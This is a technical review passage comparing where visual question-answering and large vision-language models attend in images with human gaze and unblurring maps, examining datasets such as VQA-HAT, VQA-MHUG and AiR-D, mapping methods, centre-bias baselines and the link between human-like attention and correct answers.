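Tavakoli and colleagues ranked eight saliency models by how well they matched human attention. Rankings from two gaze datasets with different pictures correlated at 0.95, but rankings from gaze and mouse data on the same pictures correlated at only 0.73. They advise against comparing models on mouse data alone. The study covered only eight models, none of which answered questions, but this is its most relevant result for VQA because the comparisons on VQA-HAT are also meant to rank models.

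### Four models that fit the trend and one that does not

Sood and colleagues compared their gaze maps with five models that won or came second in the VQA challenges from 2017 to 2020. MFB, BAN, Pythia and one version of MCAN take region proposals as input, while the other version of MCAN takes a grid of image features. The team trained each model 12 times from different random starting points and kept the nine most accurate runs. They trained the models only on the training set, so the models had not learned the answers to the questions used to compare them with people, whereas ViLBERT probably had.

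| Model | Accuracy | Image: rank correlation | Image: divergence | Question: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFB | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.523 | 0.225 |
| BAN | 65.91% | 0.582 | 0.469 | -0.132 |
| Pythia | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.479 | 0.251 |
| MCAN, regions | 67.24% | 0.602 | 0.467 | -0.042 |
| MCAN, grid | 70.24% | 0.509 | 0.537 | -0.059 |

Among the four models with region proposals, accuracy and agreement with human attention on the image rise together, as they did on VQA-HAT. The differences between BAN and Pythia are negligible on both measures, so the four models effectively form three levels. The grid version of MCAN is the most accurate model by three points, but its attention is the least like people's by both rank correlation and Jensen-Shannon divergence (where lower is closer). The correlation between the models' rankings by accuracy and by agreement is 1 for the four region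 models and falls to 0 when the grid model is included.

The two versions of MCAN make a better comparison than most because they share an architecture. Switching from regions to the grid raised accuracy by 3.00 points and lowered the correlation with people by 0.093. However, the grid features came from a different image network, and better features could explain the gain in accuracy. Chen and colleagues also tested models with both kinds of input, and the grid versions usually answered less well than the region versions, so a grid does not by itself make a model more accurate.

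The grid model's 0.509 is hardly better than a central blob. The blob's 0.473 is its average correlation with single viewers, while the models face the average of three viewers, which is less noisy and easier to match. If two viewers correlate at 0.769, the blob's score against the average of three should be about

$$\frac{0.473}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.769)/3}} \approx 0.51$$

The most accurate model in the study matched human gaze about as well as a map that ignores the picture. The region version of MCAN beat that map by about 0.09.

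The grid model's attention also varied more from one training run to the next. Its correlation with human attention had a standard deviation of 0.026 over the nine runs, compared with 0.003 or 0.004 for the region models. Some of its runs may therefore have matched human attention as closely as MFB did, but the gap to the region version of MCAN is more than three standard deviations. Training apparently does not tightly constrain where the grid model's attention falls.

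Region proposals probably explain part of the difference. An object detector draws them around objects, which people tend to look at, so even a poorly placed weight often lands where a person would look. As Sikarwar and Kreiman point out, the boxes also restrict where a model can attend. A grid model, by contrast, can put weight on a patch of empty wall.

Region maps may also score higher because they are smooth. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* compares four small captioning models trained on the same data. Two spread their attention almost evenly over 195 of 196 cells and reached 81% to 89% of the human ceiling. The two with sharper attention reached 47% to 74%, but their maps changed more when the task changed. The researchers suggest that a diffuse map does well because it covers where people look while exploring. Large overlapping boxes could have a similar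 effect in VQA, although nobody has tested this on VQA-MHUG.

Large vision-language models generally take in the image as a grid of patches, but this does not seem to rule out human-like attention. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models with people who were searching for an object. Maps from Gemma, one of Google's open models, correlated at 0.70 with the gaze of people doing the same search and at 0.16 with the gaze of people who were just looking. Searching is simpler than answering a question, and these are Pearson correlations, so the 0.70 cannot be compared directly with the 0.509. There is also newer gaze data for VQA itself, for example in *HumanVQA* (2026).

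### Agreement on the words of the question

Each model also gives weights to the words of the question, and Sood and colleagues compared these weights with how people read the question. The weights correlate modestly with human reading for Pythia (0.251) and MFB (0.225). The correlations for the other three models are slightly negative, so the words people looked at most tended to rank a little lower in these models. The most accurate models are not the most human-like on this measure either.

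The correlation for a single question is not very informative, because two unrelated rankings of six words typically have a correlation about 0.45 away from zero. The average over nearly 4,000 questions is much more precise, but without a human ceiling for words it is hard to say how good 0.251 is. Readers tend to skip short words like "the" and spend longer on long ones, partly for reasons unrelated to which words matter for the answer.

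MCAN's low scores may partly come from the researchers' use of weights from the last layer, where the word vectors have already mixed. Jain and Wallace raised the same difficulty about networks that read text.

### Agreement on questions answered correctly

An average over the whole dataset cannot show whether a model does better on the particular questions where it attends like a person. For that, Sood and colleagues used ordinal logistic regression, a method for predicting an outcome that has an order but no even spacing. The outcome is the model's accuracy score on one question. The predictors are the model's agreement with people on the text ($x$), its agreement on the image ($y$), and the interaction of the two. In its usual form, the regression estimates

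$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score} > k)}{P(\text{score} \le k)} = a_k + b_x x + b_y y + b_z xy$$

for each score level $k$. If $b_x$ is positive, closer agreement on the text goes with better answers. The interaction term allows agreement on the image to matter more, or less, when the model also agrees with people on the text.

The paper reports t-values (estimates divided by their standard errors) for a decrease in agreement, so a negative value means that less human-like attention went with worse answers.

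| Model | Text | Image | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFB | -3.32 | -0.05 | -0.21 |
| BAN | -2.20 | -3.62 | 0.53 |
| Pythia | -2.83 | -1.83 | -1.81 |
| MCAN, regions | -5.50 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| MCAN, grid | -4.60 | -8.32 | -8.33 |

Agreement on the text predicts correct answers in all five models. The paper reports that agreement on the image also does so in three: the grid version of MCAN, BAN and Pythia. Pythia's result is doubtful because its t-value is -1.83 (p ≈ 0.07), and the usual two-sided test at the 5% level requires a value beyond ±1.96. It passes only the more lenient one-sided test, where the threshold is 1.64. That test is reasonable if the researchers had ruled out an effect in the other direction beforehand. On the two-sided test, agreement on the image predicts correct answers in two of the five models. BAN's result for the text (-2.20) passes either test, but it is not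 very strong given that it is one of fifteen results.

A t-value measures how certain an effect is rather than its size, and with about 3,900 questions even a small effect produces a large t-value. If each question counts as one observation, the grid model's t-value of -8.32 is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.13 between agreement and correctness, and BAN's -2.20 to one of 0.04. Knowing how human-like a model's attention was would therefore only slightly improve a guess about whether its answer was correct.

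It may seem contradictory that the grid model has the lowest average agreement on the image and also the strongest link between agreement and correct answers. But the average describes the general level of agreement, while the regression describes how agreement varies around that level. Suppose the grid model answers 70% of the questions correctly, with an average agreement of 0.53 on those and 0.46 on the rest. Its overall average is then 0.509. Suppose a region model has an agreement of 0.602 whether its answers are right or wrong. The region model is always closer to people, but only in the grid model does closeness say anything about the answer. (The split between right and wrong answers is invented, but the averages are the real ones for the two versions of MCAN.)

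Region proposals could also explain this. If the boxes keep a model's attention on objects, its map will resemble a human map fairly well even when the model misinterprets the question. A grid model has no boxes to guide its attention, so its map may resemble a human one mainly when it has located the relevant part of the image.

None of this shows that human-like attention causes right answers. If someone asks for the colour of a bus filling the middle of the picture, people look at the bus, almost any model attends to it, and the model will probably name the right colour. If the question is about a small sign in a crowded street, all three are less likely. The difficulty of the question would then produce a link between human-like attention and right answers even if attention had no effect on the answer. The same could happen with text, since models may find short, simple questions easier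 to read in a human-like way and easier to answer. VQA-MHUG labels each question's type and difficulty, but the regression uses neither.

Sood and colleagues conclude that making the models' attention to text more like people's would improve all five models. Their results are a good reason to try this, but only an experiment that changes nothing but the attention could confirm it.

### Scoring attention one step at a time

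AiR-D lets researchers compare people who answered a question correctly with people who answered the same question incorrectly. Chen and colleagues took their questions from GQA, where a program writes questions from a list of the objects in each photograph and the relations between them. They kept only photographs with at least 16 listed relations, and questions whose relevant objects took up no more than 4% of the photograph. One of the researchers then hand-picked 1,422 clear questions about 987 photographs.

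The 20 participants made many mistakes because the objects were small and they had only three seconds with each picture. On average, 77.64% of answers were correct. Everyone was right on 479 questions, and 934 had both right and wrong answers.

Each GQA question breaks down into steps that refer to particular objects, such as the jeans, the girl and the bag in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues score an attention map separately for each step. They first standardise the map by subtracting its average $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$. Then they average the result over the box $B$ around the relevant object:

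$$\text{score}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c \in B}\frac{A_c - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $A_c$ is the attention at point $c$. A score of 0 means that the object received no more attention than the average part of the picture, and a score of 2 means two standard deviations more. If a map put all its attention evenly on an object covering 4% of the picture, the score would be $\sqrt{0.96/0.04}$, or about 4.9. When any one of several objects would do, the best-scoring one counts. When a step needs several groups of objects, the score is the average over the groups.

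The score is less suitable for questions about objects that are not in the picture. If the question asks about a red bottle and the picture contains none, the objects counted as relevant are those of the 20 kinds that most often appear with bottles, and a viewer may have had little reason to look at them.

### How people who answered correctly looked

For each question, Chen and colleagues made one map from the people who answered correctly and another from those who did not. The table gives the average scores for each kind of step, alongside those of UpDown, a VQA model that receives region proposals.

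| Step | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | UpDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read off an attribute, such as a colour | 4.17 | 2.03 | 3.24 |
| Relate one object to another | 3.58 | 2.38 | 2.24 |
| Check whether an object has an attribute | 3.58 | 2.51 | 2.09 |
| Find objects of a kind | 2.95 | 1.98 | 1.59 |
| Narrow them down by an attribute | 2.93 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Compare objects | 2.72 | 1.86 | 1.20 |
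| Decide whether either of two things holds | 2.53 | 1.36 | 1.86 |
| Decide whether both of two things hold | 2.26 | 1.54 | 1.33 |

In every kind of step, people who answered correctly looked more at the relevant objects than people who answered incorrectly. The difference was largest when they had to identify an attribute, probably because people have to look at a small object to name its colour.

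The comparison seems to cover only the 934 questions that some people answered correctly and others incorrectly. Average accuracy on those works out at 66.9%, close to the 67.0% the paper lists for questions that involve finding objects of a kind, which is how most GQA questions begin. If the comparison is limited to those 934 questions, the people who were right and the people who were wrong saw the same questions and pictures, so easy questions cannot explain the difference between the two groups, although they could in the regression on VQA-MHUG.

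People who answered incorrectly looked around about as much as people who answered correctly, making 10.27 fixations per picture compared with 10.12, and their gaze was just as central. But they looked at different things, often at something eye-catching that had nothing to do with the question. In one example, the people who missed the girl in jeans had looked at a skirt.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. On questions that divided people, an average of about 13 of the 20 answered correctly and seven answered incorrectly. A map from seven people is noisier than one from 13, and noise raises the standard deviation in the formula, which lowers the score. Comparing maps from equal numbers of people would show how much this matters, but the extra noise seems unlikely to explain a drop from 4.17 to 2.03.

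After a first look around, people who would answer correctly and people who would answer incorrectly both turned to the objects that the question required first. In the third second, those who would answer correctly moved on to the objects needed for the last steps, while the others' gaze became less accurate. This less accurate gaze may have caused the wrong answers, or it may have resulted from failing at an earlier step. A person who has not found the girl, for example, has to keep searching and has no reason to look to her left.

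*Attention in Reasoning*, the longer version of the AiR paper, found that people who answered correctly looked at more similar places than people who answered incorrectly. Predicting where half of a group looked from where the other half looked gave an AUC of 0.895 for correct answers and 0.864 for incorrect ones. Models, in contrast, had more similar attention when they were wrong. The attention maps of the models UpDown and MUTAN had a rank correlation of 0.610 when both answered correctly and 0.698 when both answered incorrectly, and all six pairs of models tested showed the same pattern. The researchers think that models are misled by the same distractions, while people go wrong in more varied ways.

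People's attention scores also correlated weakly with their accuracy across questions. The correlation was highest for steps that compare objects (0.329) and close to zero for steps that narrow objects down (0.051). For steps that read an attribute, the correlation was similar in two models, at 0.331 for UpDown with region proposals and 0.370 for MFB. For comparisons, it was 0.217 for UpDown and -0.096 for MFB, so the link depends on the model as well as the step.

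UpDown's attention was also most accurate, and its answers worst, when the step was reading off an attribute. Its attention scored 3.24, well above that of the people who answered wrongly, but it gave the right answer an average probability of only 0.287. Chen and colleagues put this down to poor recognition, meaning the model attended to the right object but failed to identify what was there. The form of the questions must also contribute, since a colour or material has many possible values, while most of the other steps end in a yes or no. But people got 63.3% of the same open questions right, so UpDown's main problem there was probably not where it attended.

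## Large vision-language models compared with human maps

Like UpDown, large vision-language models can attend to the right object and still fail to identify it, but it is harder to establish where they attend. UpDown has one set of weights over the picture, while a large model computes hundreds of sets across dozens of layers for each word of its answer. Researchers have to reduce these to one map before comparing it with a person's, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. Two 2025 papers compared such models with VQA-HAT. One reported rank correlations of about -0.20 and the other 0.25, against 0.434 for ViLBERT.

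### Drawing a map by blurring and restoring pixels

The negative scores come from Xing and colleagues, who tested LLaVA-1.5 and the newer LLaVA-OneVision. They made attribution maps by searching for a small part of the picture that the answer depends on. They chose this method over attention weights because some recent models process a picture with several encoders or in several crops, which makes it hard to trace a weight back to a place in the picture.

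Their method first picks out the words of the answer that depend on the picture. In one example, they asked LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture, and it wrote "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." Most of this sentence would be about as likely without the picture. "Was" and "by" follow from grammar, and once the model has written the start of "Leonardo", the rest of the name is almost certain. To find the words that do depend on the picture, Xing and colleagues compute a log-likelihood ratio for each token $a_t$ (a word or part of a word):

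$$\text{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid \text{picture}) - \log P(a_t \mid \text{blurred picture})$$

Both probabilities also depend on the question and the tokens before $a_t$. Suppose the start of "Leonardo" has a probability of 0.60 with the picture and 0.03 with a fully blurred one. Its log-ratio is about 3.0. If "by" has probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97, its log-ratio is only 0.01. The method keeps tokens whose log-ratio is above a threshold, but never the first token of the answer, whose probability often depends on how the sentence will be built. The score $f$ is the sum of the kept tokens' log-probabilities.

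The second step searches for a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. If $I$ is the picture and $\tilde{I}$ its blurred version, the masked picture is

$$\Phi(M) = M \odot I + (1-M) \odot \tilde{I}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel stays sharp where $M$ is 1 and becomes blurred where $M$ is 0. An optimiser then adjusts the mask to make the following as small as possible:

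$$f(\Phi(M)) - f(\Phi(1-M)) + \lambda \lVert 1-M \rVert_1 + \text{terms for smoothness and stability}$$

The first term rewards blurring the pixels that the answer needs. The second rewards selecting pixels that still lead to the same answer when only they are sharp. The third penalises every blurred pixel, which keeps the region small.

This method resembles the VQA-HAT task, in which workers had to sharpen as little of the image as possible. If a model needs the same evidence as people, the method should find roughly the regions that people sharpened.

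The maps seem to mark the parts of the image the models use. On questions from MMVP, a set of image questions chosen to be hard for one widely used image encoder, removing pixels in the order given by the new maps lowered LLaVA-1.5's score much faster than using Grad-CAM's order, with an average score during removal of 0.366 compared with 0.679 (lower is better). Restoring pixels in the same order also raised the score faster, with an average of 0.811 compared with 0.441 for Grad-CAM (higher is better). The test favours the new maps because the search optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures, but the differences are large.

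The rank correlation with VQA-HAT was -0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and -0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision, and the soft overlaps were 0.010 and 0.012, respectively. Xing and colleagues conclude that the regions these models rely on can differ significantly from those humans attend to.

### Why the correlation might be negative

A negative correlation means that the models relied more on the parts that people left blurred, which is much stranger than no agreement. If the margins in the paper (0.003 and 0.004) are standard errors, both scores are almost 50 or more standard errors below zero, too far to be explained by chance.

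Human maps concentrate near the middle of the picture, so a map that favours the edges would correlate negatively with them. Xing and colleagues don't report scores for a central blob, a random map or another person's map, so their comparison can't show whether this happened. In their main experiments they left out questions that the models can answer without the picture, but they don't mention doing so for this comparison. Maps for such questions would be fairly arbitrary, which would pull the average correlation towards zero but wouldn't make it negative.

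*GLIMPSE*, the paper that reported 0.25, suggests that the negative scores may be an artefact of a search that rewards scattered, sparse maps. Sparsity alone probably isn't enough, as a calculation that appears in neither paper shows. Suppose a map marks $k$ of $n$ cells and leaves the others in a random order. The correlation is lowest if the marked cells are exactly the $k$ cells that people used least, and its expected value is then

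$$E[\rho] = -\frac{3k(n-k)}{n^2-1}$$

On the usual grid of 196 cells, this reaches -0.20 when $k$ is 14. A map marking 14 cells would have to consistently pick the 14 least-used ones to get the reported score. A sparse map that marked cells at random would average zero. For sparsity to matter, the search must also have left some pattern in the unmarked cells, such as slightly higher importance near the edges.

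The correlations may also be negative simply because the mask was not inverted. In the objective above, pixels that matter for the answer get mask values near 0, and irrelevant pixels get values near 1. But Xing and colleagues say that high values in the finished heatmap mark the important pixels, so the calculation has to replace $M$ with $1-M$ at some point. If the comparison with VQA-HAT skipped this step, both correlations have the wrong sign and the real values are 0.201 and 0.195. That would place the two models a little below the 2016 attention maps and close to the result in *GLIMPSE*.

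There is also evidence against this explanation. The good results for removing and restoring pixels mean that the maps had the right orientation in those tests. The overlaps also fit a correctly oriented map better, provided that both maps run from 0 to 1. An unreversed mask is close to 1 almost everywhere, so its overlap with a human map would roughly equal the human map's average value. An overlap of 0.01 would then mean that people had sharpened only about 1% of the picture, which seems too little. The appendix with these results does not specify which version of the mask was compared with the human maps, so only the code could confirm it. Until then, the negative sign is weak evidence that large models rely on what people ignore.

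### Six maps of the same model

*GLIMPSE* shows how much the mapping method matters. It uses six methods to map the attention of one model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, and compares each map with the averaged VQA-HAT maps described earlier, excluding yes-or-no questions.

Its own method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the next word would change if that weight changed. It discards negative products and combines the heads, giving more influence to those that attend where the gradients are positive. It then sums the layers, weighting later ones more, and averages over the words of the answer. Words count for more if the model was confident about them and if they relate closely to the question.

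The table also includes two tests of faithfulness. The first removes the 30% of patches that rank highest in a map and averages the model's confidence in its answer as they are removed. Confidence is scaled so that 1 is the model's confidence with the full picture and 0 is its confidence with a blurred one, and a lower average is better. The second test starts with the blurred picture and restores the same patches, so a higher average is better.

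| Map | Rank correlation with people | Confidence while removing patches | Confidence while restoring patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over layers | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Attention, multiplied through the layers | -0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers | -0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Attention times gradient, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
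| *GLIMPSE* | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| People's own maps | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The correlation ranges from -0.153 to 0.250, even though the model and its answers stay the same. Leaving out the early layers is enough to change it from -0.153 to 0.171. A negative correlation can therefore come entirely from how researchers make the map, which is another reason to be cautious about the result for the LLaVA models.

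The two maps that agree most with human maps also do best on both tests of faithfulness, which measure how well a map shows what the model uses. Agreement and faithfulness do not always go together, as the 2016 results for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation showed. Six maps of one model are a small sample, but they suggest that a low agreement score often reflects a poor map as much as a real difference between the model and people.

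The last row of the table shows that removing the patches people had used lowered the model's confidence more than removing the patches in any of its own maps, and that restoring them helped the model most. So the model must rely on much of the same evidence as people, even though none of its maps has a rank correlation above 0.25 with the human maps. Part of the advantage may come from the shape of the human maps, because a person usually sharpens a connected region. Removing that region deletes an entire object, while removing scattered patches can leave enough of the object to recognise. Removing the middle of every picture would be a useful comparison, since it would also delete many whole objects, but *GLIMPSE* does not include it.

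The paper also doesn't compare a central blob with the human maps. By the calculation used earlier for VQA-MHUG, a blob that correlates at 0.458 with one person's map should reach about 0.53 with the average of three, about twice the best score in the table (0.250). That best score may also be slightly too high, because the paper reports the settings that gave the best results.

Some of the remaining disagreement is harmless. When asked "What type of court is this?", the model answered that it was a clay tennis court and relied on the orange surface and the lines, while people had mostly sharpened the player. Either kind of evidence is enough to answer the question. The model also explained that the surface and lines are typical of clay courts, and its map covers the evidence for that explanation too. VQA-HAT workers needed only enough of the picture for a short answer, so a model may score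 lower simply because its answer includes an explanation.

### When a model attends to the right place and answers wrongly

*GLIMPSE* does not report whether agreement with people was higher when the model answered correctly. The best-known test of where large models attend when they are wrong is in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025), which used TextVQA, a dataset of questions about writing in photographs. It compared the models' attention with a box around the text that contains the answer. Unlike a human attention map, the box leaves out anything else a person would look at to find the answer. If the question is about the number on a goalkeeper's shirt, the box contains the number but not the goal, which a person might use to identify the goalkeeper.

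Zhang and colleagues measured attention just before the model wrote the first word of its answer. Models put a lot of weight on certain patches whatever the question. To correct for this, they divided each patch's weight by its weight under a fixed instruction, "Write a general description of the image," and called the result relative attention. For example, if a patch of sky has a weight of 0.020 in both cases, its relative attention is 1. If a street sign has a weight of 0.010 under the question and 0.002 under the instruction, its relative attention is 5, even though its raw weight is lower than the sky's. The division should also remove much of any centre bias, since a preference for the middle of the image would appear in both maps.

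They then added up the relative attention inside the answer's box and divided it by the average for all boxes of that size in the picture. A ratio of 1 means the box got an average amount of attention. A ratio of 4 means at most a quarter of the boxes got as much.

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models. In all four, the average ratio was well above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. They conclude that the models attend to the right places but have trouble making out small details.

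The comparison between right and wrong answers is weakened, however, because the largest possible ratio depends on the size of the box. If all the attention falls inside the box, the ratio is roughly 200 when the box covers 0.5% of the picture, but about 20 when it covers 5%. Wrong answers are more common with small boxes, which could raise their average ratio and hide somewhat poorer attention when the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not report the ratio for each box size, so it is unclear how much this matters.

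Their main evidence about details comes from an intervention in which they cut out a square around the answer's box, enlarged it and gave it to the model along with the full picture. The table shows accuracy for boxes that cover less than 0.5% of the picture ("small") and at least 5% ("large").

| Model | Small, picture only | Small, with crop | Large, picture only | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
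| BLIP-2 | 12.13% | 55.76% | 36.32% | 45.73% |
| InstructBLIP | 21.79% | 69.60% | 45.30% | 53.39% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38% | 69.95% | 50.65% | 56.96% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42% | 70.35% | 68.60% | 71.05% |
| GPT-4o | 65.76% | 75.63% | 69.17% | 71.72% |

The crop helped every model, especially when the answer was small. But it both shows the text at a higher resolution and indicates which part of the picture matters, so it would also help a model that had been attending to the wrong sign.

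Zhang and colleagues at least partly separated the two effects by using the model's own relative attention to choose the crop, which adds no outside information about where the answer is. On TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 47.80% to 55.17%, and InstructBLIP from 33.48% to 45.44%. LLaVA-1.5's gain is a little under half of the roughly 17 points it gained from the annotated box, averaged over all sizes. So the model had often located roughly the right area but needed a sharper view of it. The annotated box's larger gain suggests that the model's attention was not always good enough, although an imperfect rule for turning attention into a crop could also explain some of the difference.

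On VQA v2.0, where the relevant objects are usually larger, the same kind of crop raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy only from 75.57% to 76.51%. Poor resolution is therefore unlikely to explain most of its mistakes on questions like those in VQA-HAT. Cropping also helped less with questions about counting or relations, because a single crop covers only one region. Most of these models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones generally process images at a higher resolution.

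### Other links between attention and correct answers

Other studies did find a difference between right and wrong answers, among them *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, discussed earlier.

In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested models on visual puzzles such as mental rotation and paper folding, with the possible answers drawn in the picture. People solved about 80% of the puzzles, and the best models solved fewer than half. For 200 of the puzzles, they measured how much attention fell on the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning. The correct option got more attention than the other options when the model was right (0.24 against 0.16), but almost the same amount when it was wrong (0.18 against 0.17). Attention to the correct option correlated with accuracy at 0.34, or at 0.41 when measured as the relative attention that Zhang and colleagues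 had introduced.

Wrong answers did not come with extra attention to the wrong option the model chose, so the model does not seem to simply attend to whichever option it is about to choose. The link between attention to the correct option and accuracy seems real, though modest. Even on the puzzles where the correct option received the most attention, the model was well below people in accuracy.

The difference between the tasks may explain why Sinha and colleagues found a link and Zhang and colleagues did not. A model can tell where to attend from the question "What number is on the goalkeeper's shirt?", and the difficulty is in reading the number. In a puzzle, all the options look plausible at first, and the main difficulty is finding the correct one. A model can hardly single it out before solving at least part of the puzzle, so attention should be a better sign of success in puzzles, though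 it may not be the cause.

Xing and colleagues studied the same issue by hand, sorting each model's answers to 100 random examples by whether the answer was correct and whether the map marked a plausible region. All four combinations occurred. For questions about the scene as a whole, the models were usually right with a plausible map. For questions about reasoning or spatial relations, they often failed even though the map marked the right region. LLaVA-OneVision had more plausible maps than LLaVA-1.5 on most kinds of question but was not always more accurate. Cambrian, a model with several image encoders, did well at counting but often relied on regions that made little sense to a person.

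These observations are useful as illustrations, but the 100 examples are divided among five kinds of question and four combinations, so each group contains only five on average. Xing and colleagues also describe the sorting as subjective, and someone who knows an answer is wrong may be quicker to find its map implausible.

Xing and colleagues also found that a larger language model inside the system did not significantly change which regions mattered (p = 0.121), whereas a different image encoder did (p = 0.0008). For LLaVA-OneVision, they compared versions with 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Larger versions usually answer better, so accuracy could rise this way without any change in agreement with people. But Xing and colleagues did not test the larger and smaller versions against human maps.

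Charts are the only area where researchers have both compared large models' attention with the gaze of people answering the same questions and examined the models' accuracy. In *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 32 students as they answered yes-or-no questions about 1,620 charts, producing 4,638 gaze maps. They compared these maps with the attention of four models of between 450 million and 8 billion parameters. Closer agreement with gaze was associated with higher accuracy, both across the models and across repeated runs of the same model.

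The result for repeated runs is the more valuable of the two because the architecture stays the same. But it rests on little data, as Salamatian and colleagues did only three runs of each version they trained. Accuracy is also a noisy measure on yes-or-no questions, because a model that guesses is right about half the time wherever it attends. The correlation is encouraging for anyone who wants models to attend more like people, but it cannot show whether better attention improved the answers or better training improved both.

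Researchers have not settled on which layers to use when measuring a model's attention. Salamatian and colleagues averaged attention over the first layers of each model, where they believe the question and the picture interact most. *GLIMPSE* found that the early layers mostly add noise and gave more weight to the late ones. For their crops from LLaVA-1.5, Zhang and colleagues used a layer near the middle, chosen on a small sample of questions. Each choice may be reasonable for its own models and task, but scores from different papers are hardly comparable when they come from different layers.

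### Centre bias and the task

None of these comparisons reports the score of a map that just highlights the middle of the image. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* includes such a baseline, but for people who described pictures instead of answering questions. A map of where people looked on average in the other pictures reached 94% of the human ceiling. Molmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, also reached 94%, and Qwen3.5 with 9 billion reached 66%. Without a further test, Molmo's score could mean that it had learned only to attend to the middle.

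The researchers then used partial correlations to remove the average gaze map from the models' scores and from the ceiling. Molmo still reached 89% of the new ceiling, but Qwen3.5 fell to 32%. Molmo's agreement with human gaze therefore reflected the content of each picture, while much of Qwen3.5's came from centre bias. The same calculation would be easy to repeat for VQA-HAT.

These scores look far better than the 0.015 for Qwen2.5-VL's averaged attention, partly because the researchers used only the one of Molmo's 784 attention heads that best matched people's gaze. They checked that choice on held-out images. A large model can contain a head that attends much like a person even if the average over all heads does not. The comparison does not show that Molmo's descriptions depend on that head.

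Large models can also produce a map in a third way, by listing the places they would examine. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* used this method for its main results, so the high correlations for Gemma mentioned earlier describe its answers, not its attention weights. Qwen3-VL's maps had a correlation of 0.73 with those of people searching for the same object and 0.15 with those of people only looking at the scene. Maps from both models' attention weights matched human maps less well, but they depended on the task in the same way.

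A model that can find a stop sign will point to it, and people will look at it too, so pictures without the target are more informative. When Qwen3-VL searched for an object that wasn't there, its points still correlated at 0.45 with the gaze of people doing the same search, compared with 0.19 for people just looking at the pictures. The model apparently uses knowledge of where things tend to be, such as bottles on or near tables. This result makes it less likely that large models are generally unable to direct their attention by the task, which the negative scores on VQA-HAT might suggest.

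### How people answer when the question comes first

People's attention depends on the task too, and *HumanVQA* (November 2026) measured how much this helps them answer. Its participants answered 960 questions from ten VQA question sets, most with two answer choices. They read the question either before or after seeing the picture. They saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. The table shows the accuracy of the 100 people who took part online.

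| Time with the picture | Question after the picture | Question before the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people could look around, but only 1.8 points when they could not. Every question appeared in all four conditions, so question difficulty cannot explain the difference. The difference is probably because people who know the question can look at the relevant part of the picture. Memory may also contribute, because people who get the question afterwards have to remember what they saw.

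People also struggle with small details. On V*, a set of questions about small objects in very large photographs, participants who could not zoom in scored only 60.6%, even though they knew the question and had unlimited time. Guessing would score about 50%. An earlier study had reported 98.95% for people on the full V* set. Cropping also raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on V*, from 42.41% to 62.30% in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. For both people and the model, attending to the right place helps little if the picture is not sharp enough.

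Of the 20 models in *HumanVQA*, six scored higher than people who read the question first and had unlimited time. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, reached 93.5%. It is no longer obvious that people's maps would help such a model answer better, since it already answers these questions better than those people do.

*HumanVQA* also includes a first comparison with gaze, based on webcam recordings of 20 people. It measures how widely each map spreads over the picture. In its examples, people who knew the question looked at a smaller area than those who did not. Two models that read the question and picture together, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-11B, relied on smaller areas than two models that process them separately. This does not show that models and people attend to the same places, because two equally small areas can be in opposite corners of the picture.

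Across a larger group of 11 models, the more accurate ones tended to rely on smaller areas, with a rank correlation of -0.41 between area and accuracy. With so few models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about -0.6 to be statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether the two are linked. The researchers plan to release the gaze recordings and the models' answers, which would let others measure whether the maps overlap and whether they overlap more when a model is right.

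## Experiments that trained models to match human maps

A model may both attend like a person and answer correctly only because the question is easy. To test whether human-like attention itself improves accuracy, researchers train a model to match human attention maps more closely and check whether it then answers more questions correctly.

The basic method adds a second penalty to the usual one for wrong answers:

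$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{map}}$$

Here $L_{\text{map}}$ measures the distance between the model's map and a human map, for example by adding up $(p_i - h_i)^2$ over all cells, where $p_i$ and $h_i$ are the weights that the model and the person give to cell $i$. $\lambda$ sets how much $L_{\text{map}}$ counts in training. If $\lambda$ is zero, training is unchanged. If it is very large, the model mostly learns to copy maps, and its answers may suffer. The model sees human maps only during training, not during testing.

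### A network that predicts human maps

VQA-HAT covers only about a tenth of the original VQA questions, so Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, trained a network on the VQA-HAT training maps to predict where people would unblur the image for the rest. The network produces three coarse maps for each question and image, and a recurrent network (one that takes in a sequence step by step) merges them into a single map.

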